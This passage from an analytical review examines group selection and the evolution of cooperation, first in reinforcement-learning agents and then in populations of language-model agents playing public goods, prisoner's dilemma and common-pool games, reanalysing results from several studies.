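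Agents in these games could tag each other in every condition, so the experiment did not rule out punishment as a cause of cooperation. In Harvest, agents with successful shared networks tagged each other less than agents with individual networks did, so heavy punishment is probably not the explanation. The threat of tagging could still have deterred free-riders, even if agents rarely used it. Selection by group score would itself discourage tagging, since each tag lowered the group's score by 51 points.

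The experiment also gave every reward network perfect information about the other players' rewards, which agents in practice may not have. The error bands in the published results show variation among the agents of a population, not between independent runs.

### Assortment hidden in a shared part

Wang and colleagues drew the players at random, and F was close to zero for the players' policies. For the shared reward networks, F was 1, which is above Hamilton's threshold for any r above 1. If a network encouraged cleaning, all five players had it, so no player with a more selfish network could exploit them.

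Sharing a reward network also makes individual and group scoring equivalent for that network. The average score of the five players that use it is one fifth of the group's total, so both measures rank reward networks in the same order. The success of shared networks therefore does not show that group scoring would have worked without sharing.

A clearer test would give each of the five players a different, randomly drawn reward network and score every network by its group's total. F would then be near zero for reward networks as well as policies. According to the algebra, networks that encourage useful contributions should spread, since each contribution raises the total, but selection would be harder because each network's score would also reflect the effects of four others. The researchers did not run this test.

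They acknowledge another difference from the usual biological theory of group selection, in which individuals belong to groups that compete. Here, the policies constantly switched between reward networks. They compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread separately from the people who follow it, and to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

### Group selection among language-model prompts

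*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, applies the idea to language models by evolving their prompts instead of their weights. One of the colleagues, Edward Hughes, also co-authored the DeepMind study. According to Huynh and colleagues, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

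Both outcomes match what the theory predicts for a social dilemma, but group selection can work in different ways. If a successful group is copied whole and its prompts stay together, cooperative prompts are grouped with each other, and assortment builds up as it does in lasting biological groups. If the copies instead enter a common pool and form new groups at random, assortment stays near zero and only the group score favours cooperation. In the second case, a prompt that makes its model contribute could spread for any r above 1, although prompts that free-ride in good groups would slow its spread.

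### Whether this is cooperation without assortment

Agents can cooperate without assortment or punishment if each is rewarded with its group's total points. An agent that contributes still gives up c of its own points, but its policy is trained on the total, which contributing raises. The agent is therefore not an altruist with respect to the reward it learns from. The designer has removed the conflict of interest, so this result is not an exception to Hamilton's conclusion. The shared reward networks combine such a group score with complete assortment.

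This makes group reward practical for a developer that controls a whole team. Liang, Qu and colleagues take a related approach with MAC-SPGG, a reinforcement learning framework in which language models act one after another in a public goods game. There too, the designer sets the incentives to encourage cooperation.

Designing incentives is harder when agents belong to different people or face situations that nobody anticipated. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that if contracts cannot distinguish all relevant future circumstances, some welfare is lost under any common set of rules. The paper therefore considers prosocial agents, which value others' welfare as well as their own. In the others-only game with r = 3, such an agent contributes if it values the other members' payoffs more than a third as much as its own.

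A group total also leaves out the payoffs of agents outside the group. If a contribution mainly benefits other groups, an agent that learns from its own group's total has no more reason to make it than an agent that learns only from its own payoff.

Cooperation learned from a group reward is also vulnerable if selection later returns to individual scores. Suppose four agents trained on the group's total payoff have learned to contribute, and a fifth trained on its own payoff has learned to defect. In the five-player game with tripled contributions, the four contributors earn 1.25 each and the defector earns 3. If users then keep the agents with the highest individual earnings, they will select the defector.

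## Populations of language-model agents

Users who keep the highest-earning agents will often be choosing among language models and their prompts. Each model starts with habits from human text and later training rather than with random behaviour, and a user can change those habits by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. Cooperation may therefore be common from the start, whereas biologists have to explain how cooperators spread from a single mutant.

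None of the studies below trained a model. The researchers varied prompts, written strategies or the mix of models, and most then let the higher-scoring variants become more common. The results therefore show the effects of selection, not what agents would learn from their own rewards.

### Cooperation without a lone mutant

A changed prompt can turn many agents into cooperators at once. For example, in groups of five that play ten rounds with tripled contributions, strict reciprocators earn more than defectors only if they start above 49% of the pool. Rare mutations would almost never bring them to that share, but a company that runs most of the agents in a pool could do so by editing its standard prompt. Such an edit does not help strong altruists in one-round random groups, because their share falls wherever it starts. A later edit could remove the cooperators just as quickly.

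How cooperative a model is initially depends heavily on its instructions. Huynh and colleagues found that four of five models contributed even when nothing was at risk, but their standard prompt never stated the player's goal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When each game lasted one round, the newer models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

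Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection among the six models, starting with equal shares and increasing the shares of models with higher average payoffs. The population's average payoff, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, fell from 0.07 to 0.02, and GPT-4o died out. Selection removed the only model that tended to cooperate, as Hamilton's result predicts for one-round games.

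The same study compared lasting partners with random regrouping. When models kept the same partner for several rounds, the average payoff before any selection was 0.59. When they got a new random partner every round and saw a record of that partner's recent games, it was 0.32. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered it to 0.23. Both lasting partners and reputations can support full cooperation in theory, but the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation brought them little benefit.

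### An experiment with 512 simulated users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger population in randomly formed groups. Each of 512 users had an AI assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each assistant also had one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. A Collective prompt asked the model for a strategy that was, for instance, "altruistic" or "prosocial", and a Selfish prompt asked for one that was "opportunistic" or "self-interested".

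The model described its strategy in words and then turned the description into code. The code played the games, so the researchers did not have to query a model in every round. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

In each generation, the simulation formed random groups of either 4 or 64 users until every user had played four games of 20 rounds. Strategies could depend on how many other members had cooperated, but not on which ones. Each user then compared total payoffs with one other user, drawn at random from the whole population, and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same and 73% if the other user had earned more by the largest possible amount. Each user's attitude also had a 0.25% chance of switching at random. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and the results are averages over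 the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

A user who adopted a new model or attitude received a random strategy from the matching set, not the successful user's strategy. Selection could therefore favour a model or attitude but could not spread an unusually good strategy.

The public goods game was a whole-group game with c = 1 and r = 2. In the collective-risk game, each contributor gave up 1, and every member received 2 if at least half of them contributed. In the common-pool game, members harvested a resource that regrew, and cooperators took half as much as defectors. The welfare column shows the population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

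| Game | Group size | Users with Collective prompts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

The share of cooperative acts can differ from the share of Collective prompts. In the public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount to the total, so the welfare figure equals the fraction of possible contributions that agents made. In groups of four, agents made 65% of them, although only 40% of users had Collective prompts. Even if the Collective agents always contributed, the Selfish agents must have contributed in at least 42% of their rounds. In groups of 64, contributions fell to 4%, well below the share of Collective prompts.

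In the collective-risk game, groups of 64 would score about 24% if every agent defected, so the observed 23% means cooperation had essentially collapsed.

### Did lucky groups protect cooperation?

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection kept Collective prompts common in the small public goods and common-pool groups. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents, and if those groups do very well, other users may copy them. They publish the figures needed to test this explanation but do not use them to test it. The rest of this part uses the paper's rules and tables to go beyond its analysis.

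All-Collective groups are uncommon even at n = 4. With Collective prompts at 40%, a Collective agent has three Collective companions in about 6% of its games, and in all four games of a generation only about once in 60,000 generations. If such luck mattered, more games per generation should reduce its effect, because each agent's total would be closer to its average. But when Willis and colleagues raised the number of games from 4 to 16, the share of Collective prompts stayed at 40% in groups of four and fell only from 11% to 10% in groups of 64.

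Extra games do not change the outcome because it depends on the average payoff, which they leave the same. For the payoff differences in this experiment, the chance of copying rises almost in a straight line with the difference. Collective therefore spreads faster when its user happens to meet generous companions, and correspondingly slower when the user meets free-riders.

Small groups strengthen between-group selection in the sense of Price's formula. In a one-round game with r = 2, it contributes 0.25q(1 − q) in groups of four and about 0.016q(1 − q) in groups of 64. Within-group selection outweighs it at both sizes, contributing −0.75q(1 − q) and −0.98q(1 − q) respectively, so unconditional contributors do not spread.

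Random switching between the two attitudes would by itself keep each at about 50%, so the 40% for Collective prompts means that selection worked slightly against them. In groups of 64, selection worked strongly against them.

Part of the difference between group sizes comes from the payoffs, which gave agents in larger groups less incentive to contribute. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so a contributor gets back 0.5 of its contribution in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss per unit contributed therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.97.

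But the higher cost cannot explain the whole difference. If every Collective agent always contributed and no Selfish agent ever did, contributors would be behind by 0.25 in groups of four and 0.33 in groups of 64 on the 0-to-1 payoff scale that governs copying. Selection and random switching would then balance at a final Collective share of about 2% in either case. The observed shares imply that the actual disadvantage was only about 0.005 in groups of four and 0.04 in groups of 64. These figures are rough because the disadvantage changes with the mix of agents.

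The strategies' code shows what made the disadvantage so small. The most typical Collective strategies from all three models start by contributing, then continue if enough other members do:

- Claude's always contributes if at least half of the others did so in the previous round. Below that, it contributes less and less often, down to a quarter of the time.
- GPT's stops when less than half of the group contributed, and resumes once contributions recover.
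- Gemini's also stops after too few contributions, but later tries again at random.

Typical Selfish strategies defect in the first and last rounds but sometimes contribute in between if enough others do. Defectors therefore cannot exploit Collective agents for long, and contributions can lead even Selfish agents to contribute more.

Conditional cooperation deters free-riding better in small groups. One agent's withdrawal can easily push contributions below half and make the others stop in a group of four, but it rarely does in a group of 64, so a free-rider there risks little. The experiment thus tests conditional cooperation in a repeated game, and the 40% does not contradict Hamilton's conclusion about strong altruism in a single round.

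### Stronger and weaker selection

Willis and colleagues also varied how strongly users responded to payoffs. The chance that a user copied someone who had earned more by the widest possible margin was 56% at the weakest setting and 98% at the strongest. The table shows the final share of Collective prompts.

| Game | Group size | Weak selection | Standard | Standard, 16 games per generation | Strong selection |
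|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| Public goods | 64 | 23% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 26% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 24% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| Common pool | 4 | 61% | 56% | 54% | 12% |
| Common pool | 64 | 36% | 19% | 20% | 6% |

In small public goods groups, stronger selection cut the share of Collective prompts from 53% to 18%, whereas it should have raised their share if payoffs favoured them. The 53% under weak selection is slightly above what random switching would give, but the surplus comes from GPT. Its Collective prompts made up 17% of the population and its Selfish prompts 12%, while Claude's and Gemini's were split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Collective prompts therefore did about as well as Selfish ones in a balanced mix of models. As selection grew stronger, Selfish prompts for Claude and Gemini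 took over.

The collective-risk game in groups of four has no such steady trend, but its low figures fit the theory of threshold games. Two of the four members must contribute, and each contribution equals half of the benefit, which is above the limit of about 44% for cooperation in the one-round version.

In the common-pool game, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between a Collective and a Selfish prompt. Under standard selection in groups of four, Gemini made up 84% of the population, split almost equally between the two prompts. Under strong selection, welfare rose to 94% even though 87% of all users had Gemini with a Selfish prompt, so the prompt counts alone would have been a misleading measure of cooperation. Gemini's "selfish" strategies evidently limited harvesting enough to preserve the resource, which makes sense in a small group where each member shares in the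 regrowth.

### Random partners with visible records

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), cooperation rose among language models that met in random pairs. Each population had 12 agents, all using the same model. In each round, one member of a pair could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations, and only the written strategies changed between them.

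Donations rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot take hold when initial donations are below some threshold, but five runs are too few to locate one.

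The agents mostly met as strangers, but each donor saw how much its partner had given in the previous round, how much that partner's earlier recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. A donor could therefore reward a partner for having been generous to others, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. When the researchers showed donors only one round, Claude improved less and Gemini's slight improvement disappeared. Hamilton's model has no such records, so this experiment does not show strong altruism surviving random grouping.

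The pairings were meant to prevent the same agents from meeting twice. But each agent had only 11 possible partners, so some must have met again if everyone played in all 12 rounds. The few repeat meetings matter less than the records, which let agents respond to past conduct in almost every round.

In another version, donors could also pay to destroy twice as much of a partner's wealth. This option raised average wealth with Claude but lowered it with Gemini, which used it in 14% of encounters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents strategies for a game in which players share a restaurant bill. The strategies included punishing defectors, and the researchers found that punishment drove cooperation. They selected among prompted strategies without training the model. Neither experiment with punishment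 can test whether cooperation survives without it.

### Later models in long matches

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat. The researchers then used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. At each step, the simulation copies one agent and uses the copy to replace an agent picked at random. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. The process ends when the agents are all aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral.

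Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four later models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 12 agents played 1,000 rounds against every other agent before each replacement. The study tested each model with three styles of prompt and ran each of the 12 combinations 500 times, from several starting mixes of attitudes. Again, only the mix changed, and no model learned from the results.

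If payoffs made no difference in a Moran process, each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share of the population. The table compares this baseline with how often the aggressive attitude took over.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Chance that an action goes wrong | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 0% | 33% | 2–27% |
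| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 0% | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every combination, though only barely in some. When the attitudes started with equal shares, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Errors weakened this advantage, presumably because tit-for-tat-like strategies can respond to an accident as they would to defection.

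The payoffs from GPT-5.4 Mini's standard prompt show how cooperation could begin with even a single agent. Two cooperative agents earned 3.0 points per round from each other, and two aggressive agents earned about 1.02. When the two types met, each earned about 1.07 or 1.08. A lone cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones would average 1.07 points per round, compared with 1.02 for the others. It loses almost nothing to aggressive partners because it soon stops cooperating with them. If the game lasted only one round, it would get 0 and the aggressive agent would get 5.

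Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the 2026 experiment by Willis and colleagues, in which Selfish prompts dominated large groups, and asks whether the selection method or population size explains it. A more direct explanation is that the games differ. An agent can withdraw from a single defector in a two-player match, but not in a group of 64.

### Why a control without selection matters

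In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, language models also rewrote the strategies passed to the next generation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This rewriting could therefore have contributed to the rise or fall in cooperation, even if payoffs had no influence on which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out. The shorter records weakened cooperation, which suggests that reputation also played a part but does not show how much.

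A control without selection keeps the copying and rewriting but chooses the survivors at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included one in an experiment on arithmetic. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for the length of their output. New agents with rewritten versions of profitable agents' prompts replaced bankrupt ones. In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and also picked at random the agents whose prompts they rewrote for the replacements.

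| Condition | Correct answers in round 1 | Correct answers in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for length | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

Selection may not explain the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control, where nothing rewarded it. The control's rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, so it may have been chance, but it could also reflect a tendency for prompts to become more careful with each rewrite. The comparison of final results is more reliable, and there accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the control and significantly lower under charges for length. Selection changed only the prompts, since the agents had no memory and did not know how the market paid them.

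In eight of the ten runs that penalized length, all 20 final agents descended from a single initial prompt. This never happened in the control, which had no selection. Because agents in the same run can be so closely related, Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run, rather than each agent, as one observation, and experiments on cooperation need to do the same.

Rewriting alone can shape the results in other settings too. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models repeatedly modified computer programs without selection, and the programs still converged on recurring forms. The study did not involve social dilemmas, so it does not show whether repeated rewriting makes prompts more or less cooperative.

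The 2026 experiment by Willis and colleagues needs no separate control run to rule out a bias in the random changes, because a random switch between Collective and Selfish is equally likely in both directions. The study by Celiktemel and colleagues guards against such a bias differently, by comparing individual selection with group selection. If both versions rewrote prompts in the same way, a bias in the rewriting alone would not explain why cooperation collapsed in one and survived in the other.
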